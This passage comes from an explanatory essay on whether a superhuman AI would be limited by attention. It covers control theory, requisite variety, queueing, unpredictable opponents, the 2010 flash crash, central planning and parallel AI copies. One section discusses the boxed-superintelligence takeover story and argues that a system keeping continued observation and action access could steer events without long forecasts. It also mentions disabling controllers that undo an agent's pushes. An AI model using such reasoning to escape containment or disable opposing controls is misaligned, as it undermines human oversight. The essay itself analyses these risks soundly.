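Forecasting and steering both need about 2.32 bits of information per bounce. Predicting 12 bounces therefore takes about 28 bits, and the forecaster needs all of them in the first measurement, which means locating the ball to within the width of an atom. The controller collects the same bits a few at a time, after each bounce has magnified the error enough for an ordinary camera to see. A ball that moves at one metre per second across 5 cm gaps bounces about 20 times a second, so the controller needs about 46 bits per second, far fewer than the millions a phone camera records.

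This idealisation of pinball assumes that the controller can push the ball immediately after every bounce, as hard as necessary. A real player has only flippers and can't touch the ball while it is among the disks. The growth factor is also roughly constant only while errors are small. Once the ball has missed a disk, the same rule will not bring it back. *Invariance Properties* makes the more general point that for a linear system, the same minimum applies whether the aim is to hold the system at a point, keep it inside a region or bring it back from anywhere, but for nonlinear systems these are fundamentally different problems.

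### When the minimum is not enough

A system's errors can grow in several independent directions, and the bits needed to control them add up. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, in systems with many variables, each of these directions needs its own reliable stream of messages. If errors grow fivefold per step in one direction, twofold in another and by half in a third, the controller needs 2.32 + 1 + 0.58, or about 3.9 bits per step. Directions in which errors shrink by themselves add nothing to this total. A very large system with few unstable parts can therefore need fewer bits per step than a much smaller one.

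The controller must also receive the bits on time. If it locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and then attends to something else, the error passes 2 cm on the fourth bounce, about a fifth of a second later. Extra measurements after that won't help, because the ball is already off course. An agent that shares its attention among many unstable systems therefore has to return to each one before its error grows too large to correct.

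A controller does not always need to know exactly how unstable a system is. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a time-varying strategy for stabilising a system that grows unpredictably, using a limited flow of observations. When the system's parameters are uncertain, it also matters which parts of the measurement range the controller measures most finely. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) shows that a specially designed, unequal division of the range can stabilise a system at a lower data rate than equal divisions can. A better-designed controller can therefore need less attention, though never less than the minimum.

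Real controllers usually need to process far more bits than the theorem's minimum. The theorem counts only bits about the system's state and assumes they have already been extracted. A robot may have to process a whole image to get three useful bits about a ball. Bits from a broken sensor don't count at all. At Milford Haven, the valve display was false, so the operators could not have learned the valve's position by checking the display more often.

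### Requisite variety

Even an agent that knows exactly what is wrong needs enough different ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, stated this as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety here means the number of distinguishable possibilities. If a system can suffer D different disturbances and its controller has R different responses, the controller cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R.

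Suppose a plant can develop 12 kinds of fault, and the operator has three responses. At best, the faults still lead to four different outcomes, at least three of which the operator doesn't want. To get the same outcome every time, the operator needs 12 responses and enough information to tell the 12 faults apart.

The same reasoning gives the pinball figure again. Each bounce makes the uncertainty in the ball's position five times as wide, so the ball could be in any of five places that the controller needs to treat differently. A controller with only four corrections cannot bring the ball back from all five. It needs at least five corrections, or log₂(5) bits of choice, at every bounce. For the same reason, extra computing power would not help a system that can watch everything in a refinery but move only one valve.

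Ashby's law applies only when a given response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Shutting down a unit deliberately breaks this condition, because it brings nearly every fault to the same result, a stopped unit. This makes an emergency stop very useful to an overloaded operator, who does not need to know which fault has occurred. Ashby contrasted a fencer, who must answer each of his opponent's moves, with a tortoise, whose shell blocks most attacks without any decision by the tortoise.

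### Ways to need less attention

An agent can often arrange its affairs so that it has less to watch, but each way of doing so costs something.

Buffers are stocks or margins that absorb disturbances. Suppose a tank between two parts of a plant has room for another 50 cubic metres. If the first part delivers 5 cubic metres an hour more than the second part uses, nobody has to act for ten hours. Doubling the spare room gives twenty hours. But the tank costs money and takes up space, and if it holds something flammable, a larger tank makes a fire worse. It can also hide a fault, because nobody downstream notices a problem until the tank is full.

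Buffers help much less against errors that grow exponentially. Doubling the error a pinball player can tolerate, from 2 cm to 4 cm, gains less than half a bounce, and a margin ten times as wide gains only about one and a half. A margin that protects a plant from slow drift may therefore be nearly useless against a runaway chemical reaction, and an agent that has learned to trust its margins in drifting systems could trust them too much where errors grow exponentially.

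An agent can instead change its surroundings so that errors stop growing. Balls on parallel paths stay parallel when they hit a flat wall, so a pinball board with flat walls needs much less feedback than one with round disks. AI Impacts mentions that city planners try to keep traffic flowing smoothly, which avoids conditions in which it might become chaotic. Rails free a train driver from steering, but they also prevent the driver from swerving around a car on the track. Simplified surroundings save attention only while they stay simple, and the agent or its designers have to build them first. Simplifying may also remove what made the original valuable, such as the round bumpers on a pinball table.

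Slowing a process reduces the load on the agent controlling it. At a tenth of the speed, controlling the pinball takes about 4.6 bits per second instead of 46. But slowing down also reduces output, which an agent with competitors may not be able to accept. Some processes can't go slower. An aircraft stalls if it flies too slowly, and a falling stick doesn't fall more slowly because the agent balancing it works more slowly.

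Finally, an agent can avoid the situation altogether. A superhuman system trying to limit hurricane damage might disrupt storms as they form, or steer them later. One critic of Heninger's essay suggests that it might do better to change tax and insurance rules decades ahead, so that fewer people build houses on exposed coasts. This would not require a detailed forecast of any storm, but it would keep people who may want to live by the sea from doing so for decades. Avoidance also takes some attention in advance, because the agent has to know roughly where the dangerous region is. A pinball player can see the bumpers, but the edge of a financial crisis or an ecological collapse is much harder to locate.

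These methods can remove most of the demand for attention when the agent can choose its methods freely and has enough time to prepare. They are less effective when someone else designs the system or when the unstable part of the system is what makes it valuable. The risk of accidents also depends on whether a capable agent would accept the methods' drawbacks.

### Pushes that other controllers undo

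So far, nothing in the system has opposed the agent's actions. But in much of the world, people and machines correct deviations for their own purposes, and a controller with faster feedback can undo even a clever push without understanding it. A thermostat, for example, can restore a room's temperature without any information about who opened the window. If an agent shifts some quantity once a day and another controller halves any deviation every hour, less than one ten-millionth of the shift remains by the next day.

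If another controller undoes the agent's pushes, the agent must keep pushing, which uses attention, disable that controller, or push on something that nobody is watching. Opponents can also make their choices partly random so that the agent cannot plan around them. But if the agent has the fastest feedback, it will undo everyone else's pushes. The objection therefore shows that intelligence does not guarantee control, but it gives no reason to expect the slower party to win.

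AI Impacts describes a version of an old story about a superintelligent system locked in a box. The system says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which sets off a chain of events that ends in nanofactories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls the idea ridiculous because the chain would pass through chaotic processes that no intelligence could predict. This is a good objection to a plan that relies on a single action, but it does not apply to a system that can keep observing the results and acting again, which could reach a similar goal without predicting any step far in advance. Such a system would need continued access, however, so cutting off its observations or its means of acting could make its influence fade.

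### How large the demand is

Control removes much of the need for long forecasts but requires continuing attention. A single ball requires very little. At the minimum information rate per ball, a machine able to extract and act on a million relevant bits a second could control about 21,000 such balls at once. If the balls moved ten times as fast, it could control about 2,100, and fewer still if it had to keep spare capacity for emergencies.

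The demand therefore depends on how many unstable things the agent takes on, how fast they change, and how much it can simplify them beforehand. For a fixed set of tasks, such as running one refinery or one fusion reactor, more capacity could well make the demand trivial, and here the critics of the argument from chaos are largely right. An agent responsible for an economy or the weather would face far more directions in which errors grow, many of them hard to observe, and nobody has measured how many bits per second that would take. Each system the agent adds increases the demand until the agent stabilizes the system, shuts it down or hands it over.

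## Do other fast AI systems make the world harder to track?

A better computer reduces the load on a refinery's controller, because the valves close and the tanks fill at the same rate as before. It may not reduce a trader's load, because much of what happens in a market consists of other traders' decisions, and they can buy better computers too. Whether more computing power removes the limit on attention therefore depends partly on how much of an agent's world consists of other agents, and on how fast they are.

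### Why the world might stay big

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis holds that the world is too big for an agent to model fully. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, but in 2024 they gave two reasons to doubt that this growth will let later agents overcome the limit. First, sensors improve along with computers, so an agent with more computing power also receives more data. Second, computers are part of the world and other agents run on them, so the world itself becomes more complex as computing power grows.

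The first reason is the weaker one. A camera with twice as many pixels in each direction and twice the frame rate produces eight times as much data, but the extra data adds to an agent's load only if it is relevant. An agent that did well enough with the old camera can discard the extra data and do no worse. It may still want the data, because finer measurement lets it predict a chaotic system further ahead. It may also lose to a rival that uses the data, but then the pressure comes from the rival.

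In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that the world is massively more complex than any agent. His main reason is that it "contains many other agents", which he says makes this "obvious". He gives the interviewers as an example. He had been talking to them about investing, so their thoughts mattered to him, and no simulation could have told him what they were.

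But other agents make the world bigger for a given agent only if they differ from one another in ways that affect what it should do. An agent can't fit a thousand different minds as complex as its own in its memory, but if they are all copies of the same program, it could store the program once and then note what each copy is doing. Agents also rarely need to know everything about each other. A shopkeeper has to know roughly how many customers will want milk tomorrow, but not why.

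The opposing view is that many real problems have simple solutions, which a large enough agent can learn once and then keep using. One of Sequoia's interviewers suggested self-driving cars as an example, since companies have trained many of them mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers must have corrected the simulator repeatedly when it didn't match real roads, and Sutton added that something unexpected would still happen on the road. A small model of the road is evidently good enough for a lot of driving, but only because people used their own attention to fix it. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in the question, because they founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning.

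### Relative speed

A simple queue shows why it matters who else speeds up. Suppose that events arrive at random moments, 0.9 per second on average, and that an agent deals with them in order, at an average rate of one per second. Its load is 0.9. If the time each event takes also varies at random (in the way that the standard model assumes), the average number of events waiting or being dealt with is

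load / (1 − load) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

| Events per second | Agent's rate per second | Load | Average number in the system | Average time to finish with an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 seconds |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.01 seconds |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 | 0.001 seconds |
| 900 | 910 | 0.989 | 90 | 0.1 seconds |
| 900 | 500 | 1.8 | grows without limit | grows without limit |

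If the events and the agent both speed up a thousandfold, 9 events are still waiting or being handled. If only the agent speeds up, almost none are. If the events speed up a thousandfold and the agent only 910-fold, the number rises to 90, so when the load is already high, an agent that speeds up slightly less than the events can end up with a much larger backlog.

The second row is still an improvement in one respect, because the agent finishes with each event in a hundredth of a second instead of ten seconds. That makes its response to a leaking pipe almost instant compared with how fast the leak progresses. But the agent is as far behind as ever on a rival's price changes, because about nine more arrive while it handles one.

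Queues form at a load below 1 because events bunch together. If events came at regular intervals and each took the same time to handle, none would wait. Other agents can make the bunching worse by reacting to one another. Suppose 0.3 events per second come from outside, and each event provokes 0.5 more on average, which provoke others in turn. The total is then 0.3 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), or 0.6 per second. If each event provokes 0.7 more, the total is 1 per second, which is as much as the original agent can handle. The load has risen from 0.6 to 1 because the other agents have become more responsive, with no change in outside events. Chains of reactions also come in bursts, so the queue would be longer than the formula implies.

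### Predicting an opponent who predicts you

An agent could save attention by predicting its rivals instead of responding to each of their moves, but in some games at least one side can't do this. In matching pennies, players A and B each show heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If A could predict B's move, A would play the same side, but if B could predict that, she would play the opposite.

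When the prize is a dollar, each player can toss a fair coin and correctly predict that the other's chance of heads is 50%. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, showed that this solution disappears when players are uncertain about each other's tastes. In their example, the players win ice cream, milk shakes, coke or chips, depending on which sides of their coins they show, and neither knows how much the other likes each prize.

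If A, who wins when the coins match, predicts that B will very probably show tails, his best reply is to show tails for certain. If B is also a good predictor, she foresees this and shows heads, so A's prediction was wrong. Both can therefore predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both options are exactly equally good for her. Suppose B values a coke at 1 and chips at 2, and loses 1 whenever she has to buy A a prize. She wins a coke if A shows heads and she shows tails, and chips if A shows tails and she shows heads. She is then indifferent only if she expects A to show heads with a probability of exactly 60%. At 59.9% she shows heads for certain, and at 60.1% she shows tails. The values she places on the prizes could have been any numbers within a range, so there is zero probability that her forecast exactly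 matches the one that makes her indifferent.

This argument covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, and to every way of learning from the other's past moves. Their theorem concerns games close to a strictly competitive one in which each player would have to randomise. Each player's payoffs differ slightly from the standard ones, and the other player doesn't know by how much. Almost always, at least one player never learns to predict the other, however much computing power they have.

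The result applies to players who learn only from each other's actions, but AI programs might be able to read each other's code. This would mainly help agents that share an interest, since in matching pennies, showing your code helps your opponent win. Foster and Young also point out that an outsider may see regularities that the players can't use. If each player responds to how often the other has shown heads so far, the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. A regulator watching two trading programs might therefore forecast how often each will buy, even if neither can forecast the other's next order.

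A player can also protect itself without predicting anything. In the dollar version, tossing a fair coin guarantees an even chance in every round against any opponent, however intelligent, and takes almost no attention. But the player gives up the chance to profit from an opponent's mistakes.

### Learning the wrong thing about an opponent

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) found a related conflict among players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies and update them using Bayes' rule. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs don't favour particular strategies in certain ways, each player ends up choosing a strategy that the other had ruled out.

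Nachbar illustrates this with matching pennies. Suppose A and B each think that the other either always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round. A good plan for A is to copy B's first move in every later round, and a good plan for B is to play the opposite of A's first move in every later round. Neither player considers the other's plan possible. If both start with heads, A keeps playing heads while B switches to tails, and B wins every round from the second onwards. A has seen one head followed only by tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so A concludes that B is tossing a fair coin. Since every move is equally good against a fair coin, A has no reason to change and keeps losing.

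Adding more strategies to the lists doesn't solve the problem. A player who can recognise more types of opponent needs a more complicated strategy to use that ability, and that strategy will again be missing from the opponent's list. A list of every possible strategy fails too, because for any method of prediction there is an opponent that does the opposite of what it predicts, as in Legg's proof about sequences.

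Nachbar says that failure is possible, not that it is inevitable or even likely. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players need to be able to learn only the strategies that would be best to play, not every strategy on the list. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn to reach an equilibrium in many games, including coordination games, in which the players want to match each other. Two delivery companies' AI systems trying to avoid using the same loading bay at once might therefore learn to predict each other well, while two rival traders might not.

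### How much bigger the winner must be

Even if neither of two equal agents can predict the other, a much larger agent might still predict a smaller one. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1991) studied how much larger it would have to be. He modeled each player as a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next.

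Suppose the smaller machine has n states and the players can choose their machines at random. Ben-Porath proved that a larger opponent's advantage vanishes as n grows if its size is only a polynomial in n, such as n³. A big enough machine can always win by working out which machine it faces and then playing the best reply, but his construction needs a number of states that grows faster than exponentially. For matching pennies, *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) reduced this to about 2ⁿ, ignoring factors that grow much more slowly, and showed that the winning machine can't be substantially smaller.

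In Ben-Porath's proof, the smaller machine defends itself by repeating a secret list of random moves. If the list has 1,000 moves, the machine needs 1,000 states, or about 10 bits of working memory, to keep its place. An opponent with a billion states has only 30 bits of working memory, too few to hold the list even after working it out. An opponent with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states has 1,000 bits, enough to store 1,000 moves if each is a choice between two options.

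An exponential gap in states can be bridged with little memory, since 1,000 bits can represent 2^1,000 states and take up only 125 bytes. The larger agent needs enough memory to store the smaller one's secrets. A superhuman system could easily do that against an opponent with a short list of secrets, but not against one whose list was as long as the system's own memory, or one that used a physical source of randomness and had no list at all.

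Speed can be more valuable than size here. Matching pennies is hard because the players move simultaneously. A player fast enough to see the other's coin before showing its own wins every time without predicting anything. Many real contests are closer to this second version, so an agent with a large enough speed advantage may not need to model its rivals.

### Agents that include themselves in the prediction

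Meulemans and colleagues propose a way for agents to predict each other when none has such an advantage. Each agent has to predict others that are predicting it, which can lead to an endless regress. Their agents, which predict their own actions along with everyone else's, avoid this regress as long as the true universe is among their hypotheses. They then settle into a pattern in which each does nearly as well as it can, judged by its own beliefs.

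An agent of this kind can also use itself as evidence about similar agents. Meulemans and colleagues give the example of two identical copies of an AI in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Each copy can reason that the other will probably choose as it does, and so cooperate. Decision theorists have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, but the prediction that the copies will choose alike is less controversial. If most of the agents in a world run on a few AI models, an agent built on one of those models may find them much easier to track than the same number of people.

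These are still ideal agents, and real ones would find it hard to ensure that the truth was among their hypotheses. The tastes of Foster and Young's players, for example, can be any number in a continuous range, and no list of programs covers them all. An agent that had to leave out most hypotheses would lose the guarantee, and might end up like player A, sure that its opponent was tossing a coin.

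### The flash crash

Financial markets are the best available test of these ideas, because fast automated agents have traded with one another there for years. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September.

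According to the regulators, a large investor began at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The investor's program aimed to trade at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to sell them on, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the market, but increased their total holdings by only about 200.

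This trading raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. High volume usually means many willing buyers, but much of this volume came from the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes. The program finished selling in around 20 minutes, while a similar sale had earlier taken more than five hours.

The fall stopped when an automatic safeguard halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. People barely had time to notice the pause, but at the programs' speed it was long enough for new buyers to arrive and prices to steady. The safeguard worked by slowing the whole market rather than speeding up any one trader.

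Share trading had a second crisis at about the same time. Many firms had set their programs to pause if prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. When many programs paused together, the remaining traders found almost nobody to trade with, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their level moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. Pausing is a sensible way for one overloaded agent to save attention, but it may increase the load on everyone else.

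Researchers still disagree about the causes of the crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied detailed records of the trades and found that the high-frequency traders didn't change their behaviour when prices fell, so they suggested that these traders hadn't set off the crash. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, to mislead other traders' programs. The regulators' account had not mentioned him, although they had months to study the records. Nobody has established how much he contributed. The crash did not require very intelligent agents. The main failure was that the selling program attended to trading volume instead of price, which would have warned it to stop.

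### Smaller crashes and newer traders

Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for similar events on a much smaller scale. In a 2013 article they reported 18,520 sudden price crashes and spikes in American shares between 2006 and 2011, or about 14 per trading day. Each lasted less than 1.5 seconds. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times in a row, by at least 0.8% in total. The pattern of events changed at durations somewhat under a second, about how long a person takes to recognise danger and respond. Johnson and colleagues interpreted this as a transition to a market in which only machines interact.

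Anton Golub and colleagues traced many of these extreme price changes to single large orders that traders sent to several exchanges at once, which used up all the offers at nearby prices. If they are right, such changes can happen without any complicated interaction among the machines. Under either explanation, no person could have responded before the event was over, and most of the events were too brief and too small to do lasting damage.

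Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported in 2025 that trading programs in simulated markets learned by trial and error to earn more than competition should have allowed, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. In some markets, they learned to punish any trader that seemed too aggressive. In others, the extra profit came from a flaw in how they learned. A program that tried an aggressive strategy and had bad luck seldom tried it again, so it rarely got the evidence that could have corrected it. The programs' behaviour became steadier, which perhaps made it easier for them to track each other, but market prices carried less information for everyone else.

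Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) ran a simulated stock market with large language models as the traders. The models followed the strategies he gave them, and the market produced bubbles as well as realistic price changes. He warned that similar instructions could lead many such traders to behave alike, which might make a market less stable. For an agent that has to follow other traders, this similarity can make them easier to predict, but also more likely to sell at the same moment, when the agent has the least time to respond.

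These simulations use simple rules and don't show how much attention a superhuman trader would need. In real markets, faster machines didn't make trading a solved problem for other machines, but they trade with each other on most days without disaster, usually under rules that people wrote for them.

### How much of the world speeds up

Most of what people care about changes more slowly than a market. Concrete takes weeks to reach its full strength, wheat takes months to ripen, and a loaded ship can't stop quickly. Other AI systems can change plans for these things a thousand times a second, but engines and chemistry still limit how fast the things themselves change.

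The queue shows how much difference this makes. Suppose again that an agent begins with a load of 0.9 and becomes a thousand times faster, while only some of the events that concern it speed up by the same factor:

| Share of events that speed up | New load | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9 | 9 |
| Half | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| One tenth | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| None | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |

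If only a tenth of an agent's relevant events come from equally fast rivals, it will almost never have a queue of events to process. Other fast agents are therefore a weak reason to expect limited attention in an AI that runs a farm or a refinery, unless it also trades on fast markets or has to defend its computers against fast attackers. That share could grow if people give AI systems control of more things that respond at electronic speed, such as power grids that adjust to prices, because more of the physical world would then change as fast as the market does.

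A dominant system might also have no equals to track. If one AI were a thousand times faster than all the others, their moves would come slowly enough for it to respond to each one in turn. How likely this is depends on how quickly rivals can copy an advance, which can't be determined from queueing theory. The weaker agents would be worse off, because the world would change much faster than they could follow, so only the dominant system would escape the limit by outpacing its rivals.

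### Would one planner be enough?

The most complete form of dominance would be a single system that ran the whole economy. Under central planning, one organisation decides what people produce and who receives it, instead of firms and customers responding to prices. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could gather all the necessary knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. He thought prices work better because each person has to watch only a few numbers that summarise what everyone else knows. In the terms of rational inattention, people can respond to a price without attending to its causes.

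Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, discussed with Patel whether AI would change this. Besiroglu gave two reasons why central planning might work better after human-level AI. People have to process information roughly where they observe it, but AI systems could send their sensor data to one place, where larger models could think about it more deeply. An AI planner could also be orders of magnitude larger than the systems that carry out its plans, whereas chief executives don't have much bigger brains than their employees. Erdil added that markets exist partly to give people incentives, which AI workers might not need.

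Erdil nevertheless guessed that central planning would probably not be optimal, though he thought nobody had worked through the question in detail. He warned against counting only the changes that help the planner. Besiroglu agreed that a much bigger economy would also be more complex, so the planner would have more information to gather and process as its ability to do so grew. If the planner's capacity grows a thousandfold, but there are ten times as many firms and each changes its plans a hundred times as often, tracking them takes up the same share of its capacity as before.

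Patel used Apple as an example. He thought that Apple, with its current computers and staff, could probably run the economy of Uruk, a city in ancient Mesopotamia, and might even improve it, but could not run today's world economy, which includes Apple. Erdil agreed. The example doesn't prove the point, because an AI planner's capacity could grow faster than the economy it plans, at least for a while, and nobody has measured how an economy's demand for information grows with its size.

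A planner could also keep its load down by limiting how complex the economy became, much as a driver slows down on a busy street. It would have to give up some output, and the policy would last only as long as no rival economy was free to outgrow it.

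## Can many copies working in parallel remove the limit?

A central planner could be a million copies of one AI system running in parallel, each doing a share of the work. If this succeeds, anyone with enough money can buy more attention.

### The case that attention can be bought

Dwarkesh Patel makes this case using Google as an example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, hundreds of products and millions of customers, so he relies on filtered reports, dashboards and selected meetings. An AI version of Pichai could watch as much as its computer chips allowed. Copies of it could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the company's code and answer every customer's message. A larger central version would absorb what the copies learned. The copies could send it written summaries or their internal representations, or engineers could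 write specific insights directly into its weights, the numbers that store what a neural network has learned. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again".

One critic of the argument from chaos imagines an even larger AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do together if they each worked at 100 times human speed and had trillions of robot bodies to control between them.

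Copying works best when each copy can judge its part without knowing what the others see. Suppose a plant has 1,000 tanks and the only question is whether any of them is too full. A thousand copies can watch one tank each, and a copy that sees a high level can close that tank's valve itself. If the number of tanks doubles, the owner can double the number of copies.

Copies that take little compute to run could also watch things that seem unimportant. In the earlier example of rational inattention, an agent ignored a quantity that stayed still except for a large jump about once every 10,000 steps. With spare copies, the agent could leave one watching that quantity indefinitely, even without knowing that it might jump.

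In Patel's account, attention would still cost money. He imagines mega-Sundar considering whether to buy eBay, with five minutes of data-centre time left to evaluate 1,000 alternative strategies. He thinks Google might reasonably spend $100 billion a year on computing for this one role. Even with that much computing, something would have to choose which 1,000 strategies to evaluate.

### Work that has to pass through one point

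Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit on what copies can achieve when they can't share all of the work. If a share s of a job has to pass through one point, and N copies split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job would take one copy 100 hours, including five hours for a final decision that only one copy can make. Ninety-five copies finish the other work in an hour, so the whole job takes six hours. A million copies finish it in a third of a second, but the job still takes five hours. If one copy must do 5% of the work alone, adding copies can't make the job more than 20 times faster.

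| Copies | Speed-up if 5% passes through one point | Speed-up if 1% does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 100 |

Running each copy faster avoids this limit because it also speeds up the final decision. At 100 times human speed, the five-hour decision takes three minutes, and the maximum pace with many copies rises from 20 to 2,000 times that of one person. The scenario of 10 trillion minds therefore depends heavily on their speed as well as their number.

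When copies watch things and report to a coordinator, the coordinator's work grows with the number of copies. Suppose there are 10,000 seconds of watching to divide evenly among the copies, and the coordinator then needs one second to read each copy's report. N copies take 10,000/N + N seconds. Ten copies take 1,010 seconds and a hundred take 200, but a thousand take 1,010 again, because the coordinator spends 1,000 seconds reading their reports.

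Layers of coordinators remove most of this delay. If each group of ten copies reports to one of 100 coordinators, each group of ten coordinators reports to one of ten more, and those ten report to one at the top, each layer takes 10 seconds and the whole job takes 40 seconds. A million copies would need six layers, adding only 30 seconds of reading. But anything a copy sees now passes through three summaries before it reaches the top, or six with a million copies. If each summary keeps an important detail 90% of the time, the detail reaches the top 73% of the time after three summaries and 53% after six.

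### What a summary leaves out

Suppose one copy watches the flow into a tank and another watches the flow out. Either flow is normal between 40 and 60 cubic metres an hour. One day the inflow is 58 and the outflow is 42. Both copies correctly report "normal", but the tank is gaining 16 cubic metres an hour. If it has room for 50 more, it will overflow in about three hours.

The coordinator can't work this out from two reports of "normal", however intelligent it is. The reason is a theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality. A message made from some data can't contain more information about the world than the data did, and thinking about the message can't restore what it left out. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the theorem to AI systems that send each other messages. The proof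 is that anyone who has all the data could write the same summary and then do whatever the summary's reader would do, so the best possible use of the data is at least as good as the best possible use of the summary.

The proof compares the reader of a summary with a reader who can hold and use everything. When there is too much for any one agent to hold, no agent can be the second reader, and a summary may be the best that any of them can get. Tran and Kiela make the related point that a well-organised team may do better than a single agent that uses its material badly.

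In the case of the tank, each copy could send its number instead of a verdict, and the coordinator could subtract one from the other. Some questions can be answered exactly from summaries. To find the fullest of a million tanks, each copy can report the level of its own tank, and each coordinator can pass on only the highest level it receives. Totals and counts work the same way. But the coordinator, or whoever designed the system, has to know beforehand which question the reports should answer. The coordinator could ask for the exact flows later, but it would have no reason to after two reports of "normal".

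Copies could avoid the problem by forwarding everything, but then they would fail Simon's test of absorbing more information than they produce. Patel notes that a narrow channel can even be useful, because compressing information forces the sender to work out what matters.

Patel's main answer is that copies of one AI system could share their internal states directly, which would lose much less information than written reports. But some system still has to process what they share. If each of 30,000 copies reads a million tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one), together they read 30 billion, and mega-Sundar must either go through all of that or accept a shorter version. Merging what the copies have learned into one set of weights might spread their knowledge well and could make later copies better at noticing overflowing tanks, but the merged system would not be ready in time to save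 a tank that is overflowing today.

### Counting the combinations

A thousand streams of information form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Doubling the number of streams gives about four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples. So the number of combinations to watch grows faster than the number of streams, while the number of copies grows only as fast as the budget for running them.

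Suppose a copy takes one second to judge one combination. A thousand copies could check every pair among a thousand streams in a little over eight minutes, but checking every triple would take them almost two days. If each of the critic's 10 trillion minds watched one pair, together they could cover every pair among about 4.5 million streams. If each watched one triple, they could cover every triple among only about 39,000 streams. For groups of four, the limit would be about 3,900 streams.

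Most combinations don't matter, however. As Simon argued, the parts of many systems interact strongly only within small groups. If each of 1,000 streams matters only in combination with ten others, there are 5,000 pairs to watch, and doubling the number of streams only doubles the number of pairs, so copies can keep up. Engineers can also turn a known combination into a stream of its own, for example by fitting the tank with a level gauge, so that one copy can judge it alone.

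That leaves the combinations that nobody thought of, and those that matter only during an accident, such as two units of a plant that don't affect each other until a fire spreads between them. The agent could use some of its capacity to check random pairs. With 5,000 extra checks per round, it would cover about 1% of the pairs among 1,000 streams and have a 63% chance of checking any particular pair within 100 rounds. This works well for a danger that builds up over many rounds, but much less well for one that lasts only a few.

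### Teams of language models

Researchers have begun to measure how well copies of today's AI systems combine information. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task step by step, with teams of agents. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. In some teams, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. Other teams had a coordinator, debated as equals, or combined a coordinator with discussion. Each team was allowed the same total amount of thinking as a single agent, so each member could do less.

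Teams did best on financial analysis, where those with a coordinator scored 63.1% and a single agent scored 34.9%. One agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed a company's operations. The coordinator could then combine their findings.

Teams of agents did worst on a planning task based on the video game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent scored 56.8%, the best kind of team 34.6% and the worst 17.0%. To make a stone wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned one agent to look up the recipe, which took no time, and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see. Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but results varied hugely in both directions.

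A coordinator did reduce one form of inattention, in which an agent fails to use a fact it needs that someone has already established. These errors fell from 16–25% to about 8%. But the teams spent a lot of effort communicating. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a team with a coordinator 27.7, and a team with both a coordinator and discussion 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve on which doubling a team's size roughly triples the number of turns, but it is a poor guide to large teams because it mixes the effects of size and organisation.

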